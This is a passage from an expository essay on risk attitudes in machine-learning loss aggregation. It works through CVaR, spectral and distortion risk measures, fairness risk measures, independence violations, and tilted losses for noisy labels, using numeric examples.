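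If the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 are equally likely, their average is 4, and the CVaR of the worst half, 3 and 10, is 6.5. When the chosen fraction includes only part of a loss's probability, only that part counts. The worst 30% includes the full 25% probability of the 10 and 5 percentage points of the probability of the 3, so its CVaR is (0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 3) / 0.3, or about 8.83.

This treatment of partial cases matters because the average of all losses at or beyond the value at risk is not coherent in general. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, calls that average CVaR and calls the tail average expected shortfall. In the example of the two loans, each loan has a value at risk of 0, so CVaR averages over every case and equals 4. For the pair, it is 102, far more than 4 + 4. The average over exactly the worst 5% is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair, which is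 less than 80 + 80, as subadditivity requires.

In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula for the tail average that avoids sorting the losses. For the worst fraction q,

CVaR(X) = the minimum, over all anchors a, of a + (1/q) · E[max(X − a, 0)]

For the four losses and q = ½, the formula gives the following values.

| Anchor a | Average excess over a | a + 2 × average excess |
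|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The minimum is 6.5, as before, and every anchor between 2 and 3 reaches it. Raising the anchor by a small amount d increases the first term by d and decreases the second by d/q times the share of losses above the anchor. The two changes cancel when that share is exactly q. At such an anchor, the average excess is q times the distance from the anchor to the tail average, so the formula gives the tail average. CVaR is therefore an optimized certainty equivalent with the penalty function max(z, 0)/q.

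*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the set of distributions behind CVaR as all reweightings that multiply no original probability by more than 1/q. For the worst half, q is ½, so each of the four losses can have its probability raised from ¼ to at most ½. The worst choice puts ½ on the 10 and ½ on the 3, and the expected loss is again 6.5.

### Weights that depend on rank

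CVaR weights all the cases in the tail equally and ignores the rest. If the tail is the worst half of cases, the losses (1, 2, 3, 10) and (0, 0, 3, 10) both have a CVaR of 6.5, even though the second list is clearly better. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) shows that several strategies can tie for the best CVaR in this way, and breaks the tie by choosing the one with the best average.

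Acerbi's more general solution lets the weights decline gradually. The rule sorts the losses from worst to best, multiplies each by a weight for its rank, and adds the results. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the list (1, 2, 3, 10) has a risk of 4 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 5.4, and the list (0, 0, 3, 10) has a risk of 4.9. Acerbi calls such a rule a spectral risk measure. It is coherent exactly when the weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and never increase from a worse rank to a better one.

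Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs. The 5.4, for example, is the sum of 10% of the largest loss (1), 20% of the average of the worst two (1.3), 30% of the average of the worst three (1.5) and 40% of the overall average (1.6). Declining weights are sufficient for coherence because CVaR is coherent and a mixture of coherent measures is coherent.

Acerbi interprets the weights as the investor's subjective aversion to risk, and finds nothing in finance that makes any one declining profile correct. Unlike with a curved generator, the weight depends on a loss's position, not its size. If the 10 in the list became 100, its weight would still be 0.4.

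### Yaari's dual theory

Economists had reached much the same family by another route. In 1987, Menahem Yaari objected that expected utility treats a dislike of risk and a declining value of extra money as the same thing, although a person could have one without the other. Yaari's dual theory keeps utility linear and transforms the probabilities instead. It replaces the independence axiom, which concerns mixing probabilities, with a similar condition on mixing the amounts lost in each case.

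For losses, the theory uses an increasing function h with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, called a distortion. One divides the loss into layers and applies h to the probability of reaching each layer. In the list (1, 2, 3, 10), the first unit of loss is certain. The second has a probability of ¾, the third a probability of ½, and the seven units from 3 to 10 a probability of ¼. The risk is therefore

1 · h(1) + 1 · h(¾) + 1 · h(½) + 7 · h(¼)

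With h(p) = p, this is the average loss, 4. With h(p) = √p, it is 6.07. With h(p) = min(2p, 1), it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 3.5 = 6.5, the CVaR of the worst half. A concave h gives weights that decline from the largest loss to the smallest, so Yaari's risk-averse learners with a concave distortion use spectral measures.

Transforming the losses and transforming the probabilities can lead to identical choices. Suppose a lottery has loss L with probability p and loss 0 otherwise. Distorting the probability with h(p) = √p gives a risk of L√p, which is also the certainty equivalent for a learner who averages squared losses. Predictor B, with losses (0, 0, 0, 8), therefore scores 4 under both methods. The methods differ if we add 1 to every loss, since B then scores 5 with distorted probabilities and 4.58 with squared losses.

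Distortions can also fit both choices of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, which no purely convex or concave generator could. With linear losses, a person prefers an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000 if h(0.8) is below 0.75, and a sure loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 if h(0.001) is above 0.001. Such a distortion isn't concave, because a concave h never falls below the line h(p) = p, so the typical respondent fits Yaari's theory but violates the axioms of Artzner and colleagues. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) places the risk measures of prospect theory in the wider class of distortion risks.

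### Why risk seeking is incoherent

On this view, risk seeking would mean giving more weight to the best ranks. Suppose two cases are equally likely, and a learner gives the worse one a weight of 0.3 and the better one 0.7. Loss X is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, and loss Y is 4 in the first and 0 in the second. Each has a risk of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Their sum is a sure loss of 4, which has a risk of 4. This is more than 1.2 + 1.2, so subadditivity fails. The learner overweights the chance of a zero in each loss, and adding the losses removes both chances.

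Acerbi's proof shows that a single misplaced weight can make the risk of a combined loss exceed the sum of the separate risks. Suppose the weights from the worst outcome to the best are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so that only the third is out of order. Over four equally likely cases, the losses (10, 6, 3, 0) and (10, 4, 5, 0) have risks of 5.5 and 5.7, which add up to 11.2, but the combined loss (20, 10, 8, 0) has a risk of 11.4.

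If a coherent risk measure is law invariant, meaning that it depends only on the probabilities of the losses, the risk of n equally likely losses is at least their average. Rotating the list of losses, so that each loss moves on to the next case, gives n versions with the same probabilities and therefore the same risk. In every case the n versions add up to the total of the list, so their sum is a sure loss, and its risk is that total. By subadditivity, the total is at most n times the risk of the list, so the risk is at least the total divided by n, which is the average.

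A coherent measure that isn't law invariant can fall below the average. For example, if the set contains only one distribution, which gives the first case a probability of 90%, then X above has a risk of 0.4 and Y has a risk of 3.6. But this learner is risk neutral given its firm belief about which case will occur.

A risk seeker could take the lowest expected loss over the set instead of the highest. This rule satisfies the other three axioms but reverses subadditivity, so combining two positions never appears to reduce risk. That is a good reason for a bank regulator to reject the rule, but a weaker one for the astronomer pointing a telescope, who has no positions to combine and wants as many exact hits as possible. Rigter notes that risk seeking may also help an algorithm explore an unfamiliar environment. Expected utility allows both risk aversion and risk seeking, while coherence allows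 only risk aversion, so a defender of concave generators can't appeal to coherent risk measures for support.

### Fairness across groups

The view entered machine learning partly through fairness. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, define the subgroup risk as a model's average loss on a group of people, such as men or women. Ordinary training minimizes the average of the subgroup risks, weighted by group size. Williamson and Menon replace that average with a coherent, law-invariant measure that exceeds the average whenever the subgroup risks differ. The randomness therefore comes from which group a randomly chosen person belongs to.

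Consider two models and four groups of equal size.

| Model | Subgroup risks | Average | CVaR of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| G | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.205 | 0.21 |

Training on the average favours F, and training on the CVaR favours G. As the chosen fraction shrinks, the CVaR approaches the risk of the worst-off group, which Williamson and Menon connect with John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. As the fraction grows to include everyone, the CVaR becomes the average, which they connect with John Harsanyi's idea of an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone.

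The axioms need new reasons in this setting, because nobody is holding capital. Williamson and Menon argue that without subadditivity, one could make a model look fairer merely by dividing the population into smaller groups and adding up their risks. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity also make the measure convex. If the measure is monotone as well, training stays tractable when the underlying loss is convex.

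They tested the CVaR criterion on artificial data and on the Adult data set, a collection of US census records, with gender as the sensitive feature. Across 100 random splits into training and test data, they raised the emphasis on the worst-off group in nine steps. As they did so, accuracy fell, and so did the gap between the groups in equality of opportunity, which compares how often the model gives a favourable prediction to people who deserve one. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness was reasonable compared with two other training methods. With only two groups, however, the experiment barely tests the differences between coherent measures. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) extends the approach to many groups and classes. It computes a risk for each kind of error and combines these risks, penalising their deviation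 from the average.

The method can work even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Liu and colleagues consider a minority that makes up a known fraction of the population. The CVaR over individual losses at that fraction is the highest average loss that any subset of that size could have, so keeping it low protects the minority, whoever its members are. However, the subset with the highest average loss may simply be people whose outcomes are hard to predict. And if each loss is either 0 or 1, the CVaR depends only on the error rate.

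### Dislike of risk or doubt about the probabilities?

The representation theorem also supports a different interpretation of the attitude. Fröhlich and Williamson show that, for bounded losses, coherent risk measures are the same as the coherent upper previsions of the statistician Peter Walley, who wanted to describe the beliefs of people who don't have precise probabilities. On Walley's account, the set of distributions is like a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The committee accepts a gamble only if all its members do, so its decision depends on the most pessimistic member.

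Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example illustrates this kind of doubt. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference. Suppose drawing a red ball means a loss of 100, and the learner thinks the second urn may contain anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls. The worst expected loss is then 50 for the first urn and 60 for the second, and it is the same if the loss comes from drawing a black ball instead.

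A learner who uses CVaR with known probabilities behaves this way too, although it has no reason to doubt them. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated ambiguity". Sometimes the doubt is real, as when a model will be used on data that differ from its training data, and the set of distributions then naturally represents the range of conditions the model might face. But the same formula fits both learners, so a preference for low CVaR doesn't reveal whether a learner dislikes risk or mistrusts its probabilities. Telling the two apart requires seeing how the learner ranks gambles with agreed odds.

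Fröhlich and Williamson also trained models with spectral measures and obtained more robust and more risk-averse solutions. They add that the learner still has to choose how to combine two risk measures, because no objective rule settles it and there are essentially as many legitimate combination rules as risk measures.

### The loss of independence

The main objection to CVaR is that a learner who uses it violates the independence axiom. A learner who minimizes CVaR over the worst half of outcomes prefers a sure loss of 2.2 to an even chance of losing 0 or 4, because the sure loss has a CVaR of 2.2 and the gamble has a CVaR of 4. If each option is mixed half-and-half with a sure loss of 0, the sure loss becomes an even chance of losing 0 or 2.2, and its CVaR is still 2.2. The gamble becomes a one in four chance of losing 4. Its worst half now consists equally of 4s and 0s, so its CVaR falls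 to 2 and the learner prefers it.

No expected-utility learner can do this. Since u(0) = 0, mixing each option with a sure zero halves its average u, so their order stays the same.

The reversal causes trouble when decisions come in stages. Suppose a coin toss will settle whether the learner has no loss or must choose between the sure 2.2 and the gamble. Before the toss, the learner plans to take the gamble, because it values that plan at 2 and the plan to take the sure loss at 2.2. If the toss goes badly, it will take the sure loss instead. It would therefore accept a certain extra loss of up to 0.2 in advance to commit itself to the gamble.

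A learner who predicts round after round also can't replace last week's losses with their CVaR, because doing so can change the overall CVaR. For example, the CVaR of the worst half of (0, 4, 0, 0) is 2. If the learner first replaces 0 and 4 with their own CVaR, the list becomes (4, 4, 0, 0) and the result is 4.

*Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) proves that the average is the only elicitable spectral measure. A summary of an uncertain quantity is elicitable if some penalty for forecasts has its lowest expected value at the correct summary, as squared error does for the average. CVaR has no such penalty. A sure loss of 2 and a one in four chance of losing 4 both have a CVaR of 2 for the worst half of outcomes. A penalty whose expected value was lowest at 2 for each would also be lowest at 2 for an even mixture of them, because its expected value for the mixture is the average of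 its expected values for the two losses. But the CVaR of the mixture is 2.5. One therefore can't rank rival forecasters of CVaR by an average score for that number alone, although Tobias Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that one can score forecasts of CVaR and value at risk together.

Certain expectiles are the only elicitable law-invariant coherent measures. An expectile is the value at which the average excess above it, multiplied by a fixed factor, equals the average shortfall below it. Expectiles violate independence. With a factor of 3, an even chance of losing 0 or 4 is as bad as a sure loss of 3, but mixing each evenly with a sure zero changes the gamble's value to 2 and the sure loss's value to 2.25.

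CVaR still satisfies a weaker form of independence, which *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) states as an axiom. Suppose one bank faces a sure loss of 2 and another faces a one in four chance of losing 4. If they toss a coin to decide who takes which, each has a CVaR of 2.5 before the toss, and their combined risk rises from 4 to 5. If whoever draws the gamble also pays 1 to the other, each bank has a one in eight chance of losing 5 and otherwise loses 1. Each then has a CVaR of 2, so the combined risk is 4 again. The axiom requires that some transfer can always bring the extra risk from the toss arbitrarily close to zero.

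### In defence of ranks

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends choices of this kind as rational in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a person may care about both the average utility and features of the gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. She therefore adds to utilities and probabilities a function that describes how much weight the person gives to improvements that are less than certain.

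If such features matter, independence is not a neutral requirement, because it assumes that an outcome has the same importance whatever else might have happened. For the learner who uses the worst half, a loss of 4 fills that entire half when the gamble stands alone but only half of it after mixing, so the zeros that both options share change the situation. As for the coin toss, a defender can say that the learner should judge the whole plan once and then stick to it, though it is disputed whether an agent can reasonably stick to a plan that it would now reject. This question doesn't arise when comparing two predictors on a fixed list of losses, so the objection is stronger against using CVaR for decisions in stages than against using it for evaluation.

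People violate independence when they face losses, but not in the way that CVaR predicts. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. When Kahneman and Tversky mixed both options with a 75% chance of no loss, leaving a 20% chance of losing 4,000 or a 25% chance of losing 3,000, 58% chose the smaller loss. The learner with CVaR shifts in the opposite direction, from the sure loss to the gamble.

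Buchak's argument doesn't favour CVaR over other attitudes to risk, because it permits a curved utility and any increasing function of the probabilities, including those that give extra weight to the best outcomes. It answers the complaint that CVaR violates independence, but gives no reason to accept subadditivity, which in finance is justified by the benefits of combining positions.

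## Third view: the transformation only defines a different loss

On the third view, summing u(loss) is only summing a different loss, so the curvature of u need not reveal anything about the learner's attitude to risk. Statisticians in the tradition of Abraham Wald have reason to think so because they hold that a loss should already include everything the decision maker dislikes. Machine learning researchers have a different reason, which is that they often transform a loss because they don't trust some of their data.

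### Losses that already measure harm

The idea that a loss should measure harm predates the theory built on it. *Decision functions*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1887 that Gauss and Laplace looked for the measurement most advantageous to report, given the frequency and "the seriousness of the error", rather than the one most likely to be right.

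Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave this idea a general form. A decision maker has to act without knowing the true state of the world. Each action has a non-negative numerical loss in each state, and the loss from a correct decision is zero. Wald treats these numbers as part of the statement of the problem. One of his examples is a factory lot with an unknown share of defective units. The loss from accepting the lot is zero if the share is below some limit, and proportional to the excess if it is above. The statistician compares procedures by their risk, which Wald defines as the average loss plus the average cost of inspecting units.

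Suppose the limit on defective units is 5%, and accepting a lot costs 1,000 if 6% are defective and 3,000 if 8% are. A buyer who considers 8% ten times as bad as 6%, perhaps because customers start to leave, does not need a convex generator. The buyer can replace the 3,000 with 10,000 and keep averaging the losses.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage justified taking averages by showing that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing average utility. He measured an action's loss in each state as the utility of the best available action minus that action's utility. The best available utility in a state doesn't depend on what the person does, so the action with the lowest average loss also has the highest average utility. James Berger defines a loss more simply as the negative of a utility, according to *A Framework for Intergration of Loss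 Function and Utility Function* (2020).

If a loss is a negative utility, applying a convex transformation to it counts the same aversion to large losses twice. Suppose a household minds losing x thousand dollars in proportion to x², and faces an even chance of losing nothing or 8 thousand. Its loss in Wald's sense is 0 or 64, with an average of 32. A sure loss of about 5,660 dollars does the same harm, so the household should pay at most that much for full insurance. Suppose an analyst receives the numbers 0 and 64 and squares them to be careful. The average becomes 2,048, which corresponds to a harm of about 45 and a sure loss of about 6,730 dollars. The analyst would advise the household to buy insurance for 6,500 dollars, although the household would rather take the gamble.

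In data compression, log loss itself is the right scale. A program that predicts each letter of a text can store the letter in about as many bits as its log loss (with logarithms to base 2), so the length of the compressed file is very nearly the sum of those losses. A letter given a very low probability may take 20 bits, but those bits occupy no more space on the disk than any other 20 bits. Squaring the losses would penalize a file for having its bits concentrated in a few letters, which makes no difference to anyone using the file.

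### One total, several descriptions

The equivalence of the two descriptions, which Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues concede, is a bigger problem for attributing risk attitudes than it may seem. A learner who minimizes the total Brier score ranks predictors in the same order however we describe its loss, but its risk attitude depends on the description. If its loss is the Brier score, it is risk neutral. If its loss is the absolute error, its generator is x² and it is risk averse. If its loss is log loss, its generator is (1 − exp(−x))², which is convex for losses below about 0.69 and concave above. The learner is then risk averse about small losses, where it gave the actual outcome more than 50%, and risk seeking about larger ones.

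So calling a learner risk averse makes sense only relative to a particular loss, and choosing that loss as the starting point requires a reason. The expected utility reading assumes a starting point without justification.

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced the focal loss in 2017 to train programs that find objects in photographs, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. It multiplies log loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the program gave to the correct answer. With log loss, an example at p = 0.1 counts about 22 times as much as one at p = 0.9, and with the focal loss it counts about 1,770 times as much. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues get the same function by applying the generator x(1 − exp(−x))² to log loss, and interpret it as aversion to extreme losses. But Lin and colleagues wanted to keep thousands of easy examples from outweighing the few useful ones,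 which doesn't require an aversion to risk.

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues themselves warn against asking which aggregation works better on a given problem, because a new generator changes the objective as well as the algorithm. This reasoning is very close to the third view.

Redefining the loss works only when the learner transforms each loss separately, though. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to judge statistical procedures by average loss alone. They conjecture that the habit comes partly from mid-century statisticians' fondness for the mean, and partly from the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, which later decision theorists have questioned. Their own, weaker requirement is that one procedure is better than another if it is at least as likely to keep the loss below every threshold,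 and more likely for some threshold. Every increasing generator is consistent with this requirement, but so are quantiles such as the median.

A defender of the third view can treat u(loss) as the loss for any generator u, because the average of u(loss) is still an average. The median and CVaR are harder to explain this way because both violate independence, so no transformed loss has an average that ranks uncertain losses as they do. A learner who minimizes CVaR therefore has a risk attitude that can't be reduced to a choice of loss.

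### Losses chosen for convenience

The double-counting objection assumes that the loss measures harm, but nobody has checked this for most commonly used losses. Researchers train classifiers on log loss because it is smooth and rewards honest probabilities, and they fit curves with squared error because the formulas are simple. Wald admits that losses can be difficult to quantify, especially when the decision is whether to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis. He adds that even when they can be quantified, it may be desirable to replace a complicated loss with a simpler one.

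Berger (1985) gives the example of an exclusive company that considers selling its product in discount stores. The extra profit is fairly easy to estimate, but the long-term damage to the company's prestige is much harder. Berger writes that even a clear scale such as money "may not reflect true 'value' to the decisionmaker". Mou (2015) highlights this passage in *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis*, a set of slides on Berger's book.

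When a loss was chosen only for convenience, a generator can correct it. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues have in mind weather warnings, where slight errors do no harm but a catastrophic one may mean that no warning goes out. Log loss doesn't rise fast enough to reflect this, and a convex generator brings it closer to the harm. This doesn't count the harm twice, because the original loss didn't count it properly.

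On this account, however, the curve describes storms and warning systems, so a timid forecaster and a reckless one who agree about the damage should both use it. An expected utility theorist can reply that risk aversion only ever meant disliking large harms in proportion to their size, which makes the disagreement largely about words. The disagreement is real only if the forecaster would also turn down gambles that are fair in terms of harm.

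The choice of generator makes no difference when the loss is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, a common choice that Wald suggested is good enough for many practical purposes. The transformed total is then u(1) times the number of errors, so every generator ranks classifiers by their number of errors. Manski and Tetenov prove a related result. For any loss that takes only two values in each state, comparing whole distributions of loss rules out exactly the same procedures as comparing averages.

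### How a generator weights the training examples

The statistical argument starts from how models learn. In gradient descent, the usual method, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the total loss. Each example contributes the gradient of its own loss, which is the direction and strength of the change that the example calls for. With a generator, the chain rule of calculus gives

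gradient of u(loss) = u′(loss) × gradient of loss

Training on the transformed loss is therefore the same as training on the original loss with each example weighted by u′(loss). For the exponential generator with tilt t, the weight is exp(t × loss). If the loss is log loss and the model gave the label probability p, the weight equals p to the power −t.

| Probability given to the label | Log loss | Weight at tilt −0.7 | Weight under the plain sum | Weight at tilt +0.7 |
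|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.04 | 1 | 25 |

An example to which the model gave 1% thus has about 25 times its ordinary influence under the positive tilt and a twenty-fifth of it under the negative one. (The entropic risk also takes a logarithm of the average at the end. This rescales all the weights by a common factor and leaves their ratios alone.)

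The effect of the weight at 1% depends on why the model gave the label so little probability. The example may be difficult, and the model may have a lot to learn from it. Or the label may be wrong, in which case the model was right and training pushes it towards a mistake.

### A concave curve against wrong labels

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, were worried about wrong labels. ImageNet, a well-known data set, has 3.2 million images that people labelled by hand, and projects of this size often rely on paid strangers on the internet, who make mistakes. Large neural networks can memorize even completely random labels, so they learn the mistakes as well. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed the loss

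(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a number above 0 and at most 1. Since p = exp(−log loss), this is the exponential generator with tilt −q applied to log loss. As q approaches 0, it becomes log loss. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half the absolute error summed over all the classes. In between, it gives each example p^q times the weight it has under log loss, which is the column for tilt −0.7 in the table when q is 0.7.

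They built on a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues about why absolute error resists wrong labels. Suppose there are ten classes, 40% of the labels are wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely. Write L for the absolute error that a prediction would have with the true label. With p the probability of the label, the error is 2 − 2p, so over all ten possible labels the errors always add up to 18. The nine wrong labels therefore have an average error of (18 − L)/9, and the expected error with the noisy label is

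0.6 L + 0.4 (18 − L)/9 = 0.8 + 0.556 L

This is lowest exactly when L is lowest, so the best network for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels. The argument depends on the total loss over the ten labels always being 18. For log loss, that total grows without limit as the network becomes certain. Zhang and Sabuncu's loss with q = 0.7 has a nearly constant total, always between about 11.4 and 12.9, so its protection is nearly as good.

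Zhang and Sabuncu didn't simply use absolute error because networks can learn poorly with it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a network trained on clean labels with absolute error never got above 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data. With log loss, it reached 39.92% after seven. They attribute this to absolute error's equal weights, which give difficult examples no extra emphasis. Their q is a compromise between learning from hard examples and ignoring mislabeled ones.

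They also tried a more drastic version, in which the loss is constant when p is 50% or below, so those examples have no influence on training. Most examples are below that threshold early in training, so the method alternates between training the network and deciding which examples to drop.

All of these curves are risk seeking by the definitions of expected utility theory, but none of the researchers involved wanted to take risks. Zhang and Sabuncu, for example, were guarding against mislabeled data.

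### "Risk seeking" and "robust"

Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, do describe such methods in terms of risk attitudes. They call the optimized certainty equivalents risk averse and define a risk-seeking counterpart for each by changing the sign of every loss, computing the measure, and changing the sign of the result. For CVaR, this inversion gives the average of the lowest losses. With the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a fraction of one half, CVaR is 6.5 and inverted CVaR is 1.5. Inverting the entropic risk with tilt 0.7 gives the entropic risk with tilt −0.7, which for log loss favours the same model as Zhang and Sabuncu's loss with q = 0.7.

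Lee and colleagues apply the term "risk-seeking" to several methods, including one by Bo Han and colleagues in which two networks train side by side and each passes the other only its lowest-loss examples, on the theory that the rest are probably mislabelled. But they describe such algorithms as implicitly risk-sensitive techniques for doing better on the standard expected loss. They also find it ironic that other researchers concentrate on the highest losses, the risk-averse choice, for the same purpose. If people with the same goal choose opposite curves, one can't infer the goal from the curve.

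*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) describes the same family in terms of outliers, whose influence a positive tilt magnifies and a negative tilt suppresses. One illustration estimates the centre of a cloud of points with a few stray points far away. The strays pull the ordinary average towards them, but a suitable negative tilt gives approximately the geometric median, which they barely affect, and the paper calls this robustness.

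Lee and colleagues' analysis supports that name. They calculate how fast each summary changes when a small share of bad examples is added. The rate has no upper limit for the ordinary average, but for the inverted entropic risk with a tilt of −0.7 it is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on every example, and then 1% of the examples get wrong labels and a loss of 10 each. The average loss roughly doubles, to 0.199, while the entropic risk rises only to 0.114 with a tilt of −0.7 and to 3.55 with a tilt of +0.7. If the wrong labels had a loss of 1,000 each, the average would be above 10, but the entropic risk with the negative tilt would still be 0.114. The analysis covers only the score of a fixed model, and Lee and colleagues offer it as only a partial explanation of why such training works.

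Replacing "risk seeking" with "robust" could cause confusion, however, because researchers also use "robust" for the opposite choice. For instance, distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, as CVaR does, and so emphasizes high losses. This protects the model's users from bad conditions after training, whereas the risk-seeking kind of robustness protects the model from bad examples in its training data.

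### Real events and errors in the data

Which of the two readings fits depends on whether the extreme losses are real events or errors in the data. Suppose a weather service forecasts a 1% chance of a storm, and the storm comes. The log loss is 4.6, people had no warning, and the damage is real. A learner that trains with a tilt of −0.7 gives this day a weight of 0.04 and learns almost nothing from it, so it is fair to call that learner risk seeking.

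Now suppose an annotator has mislabeled a photograph of a cat as "dog", and a classifier gives that label a probability of 1%. The log loss is again 4.6, although the model has done nothing wrong. The weight of 0.04 is now the cautious choice. A learner with a tilt of +0.7, which counts as risk averse under expected utility theory, gives the annotator's mistake 25 times its normal influence and prioritizes fitting it.

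We can't tell from the losses alone which case we are in, since both are 4.6. We need outside evidence, such as a hand check of a sample of the labels. Li and colleagues make the same point about fitting a line to data with outliers, where ignoring the outliers is wrong if there is reason to believe they matter. Some data contain both kinds, such as wrong labels and a rare class that the model fits poorly. For such cases Li and colleagues apply two tilts, one within groups of examples and one across them. A learner can then suppress the stray examples inside each class and still emphasize the class with the highest loss. We would have to call this learner both risk seeking and risk averse, and it is simpler to say that it ignores bad labels and protects rare classes.

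The test doesn't settle every case, because a negative tilt can also help when all the data are correct and the extreme losses are real. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) studies losses that have no upper limit and are occasionally enormous. The average loss in a sample then depends heavily on whether the sample includes an enormous loss, so it is a poor guide to the average on new data. A negative tilt makes the estimate steadier but too low, and the paper bounds how much too low. If the average squared loss is at most 4, for example, a tilt of −0.01 lowers the value by at most 0.04.

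The tilt that gives their guarantee shrinks as the sample grows. When the average squared loss is finite, a hundred times as much data makes the tilt ten times closer to zero and the error bound about ten times smaller. They also prove guarantees for training data with outliers, and in some simple regression experiments they choose the tilt from the data and find test errors that agree with the theory. The goal is still the ordinary average loss on new data. The learner is risk neutral and uses a concave curve to estimate an average, so the curve straightens out as the data accumulate, whereas a risk preference would have no reason to fade as the sample grows.

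## Should adding a constant or changing the unit alter the attitude?

Expected utility theory and the theory of coherent risk measures disagree about what a learner's aversion to extreme losses may depend on. Two of the coherence axioms are translation equivariance, which requires that adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the summary, and positive homogeneity, which requires that doubling every loss doubles the summary. Expected utility theory requires neither. An expected utility learner who accepts both must judge every uncertain loss by its average, and so has no aversion to risk.

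### Why only the average satisfies both

The proof is short if u is smooth and has a positive slope. It uses the fact that two smooth generators produce the same quasi-arithmetic mean exactly when their Arrow-Pratt coefficients, r(x) = u″(x)/u′(x), are equal everywhere.

Suppose we add c to every loss, take the mean with generator u, and subtract c again. The result is the mean with generator u(x + c), whose coefficient at x is r(x + c). Translation equivariance means that this always equals the original mean, so

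r(x + c) = r(x) for every x and c

and the coefficient is a constant, t. Since u″/u′ is the slope of ln u′, the slope u′ must be a multiple of exp(tx). The generator is therefore linear if t is zero and exponential otherwise.

Now suppose we multiply every loss by λ, take the mean, and divide by λ. This gives the mean with generator u(λx), whose coefficient at x is λ · r(λx). Positive homogeneity requires

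λ · r(λx) = r(x) for every x and λ

Setting x = 1 gives r(λ) = r(1)/λ, so x · r(x) is a constant, k. Then u′ is a multiple of xᵏ, and u is a power of x or, if k = −1, a logarithm. The logarithm breaks the rule that u(0) = 0. It gives the geometric mean, which is zero if even one prediction is perfect.

If both conditions hold, the coefficient is a constant t and t · x is also constant. This is possible only if t = 0, which gives the plain average.

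These are old results. *Entropy and Diversity* (a 2020 book on measures of diversity) credits Nagumo with establishing the special properties of the exponential mean. *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* (2014) calls the result on positive homogeneity very classical and says the one on adding a constant "has been proved and reproved many times".

For running totals, positive homogeneity again leaves only the powers. Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Loss Aggregation and an Adapted Aggregating Algorithm*, use a 1955 theorem of Aczél to show that a positively homogeneous quasi-sum must be

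(x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)^(1/p)

for some positive p. This is the p-norm, although it is a norm in the strict sense only if p is at least 1. One can see why without assuming that u is smooth. Two generators give the same quasi-sum only if one is a multiple of the other, because in Aczél's ruler construction the choice of the mark at 1 determines all the other marks. Positive homogeneity therefore means that u(λx) is a multiple of u(x), by a factor that depends only on λ. If we scale u so that u(1) = 1, then setting x = 1 shows that the factor is u(λ), so u(λx) = u(λ) · u(x). The only continuous, increasing functions with this property are the powers.

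No quasi-sum is translation equivariant, not even the plain sum, because two losses of c would then have to total c.

### One coin toss under four summaries

The table shows what happens to an even chance of losing 0 or 4 when we add 10 to both losses, and when we double them.

| Summary | 0 or 4 | 10 or 14 | 0 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic mean (u = x²) | 2.83 | 12.17 | 5.66 |
| Entropic risk, tilt 1 | 3.33 | 13.33 | 7.31 |
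| CVaR of the worst half | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 12 | 4 |

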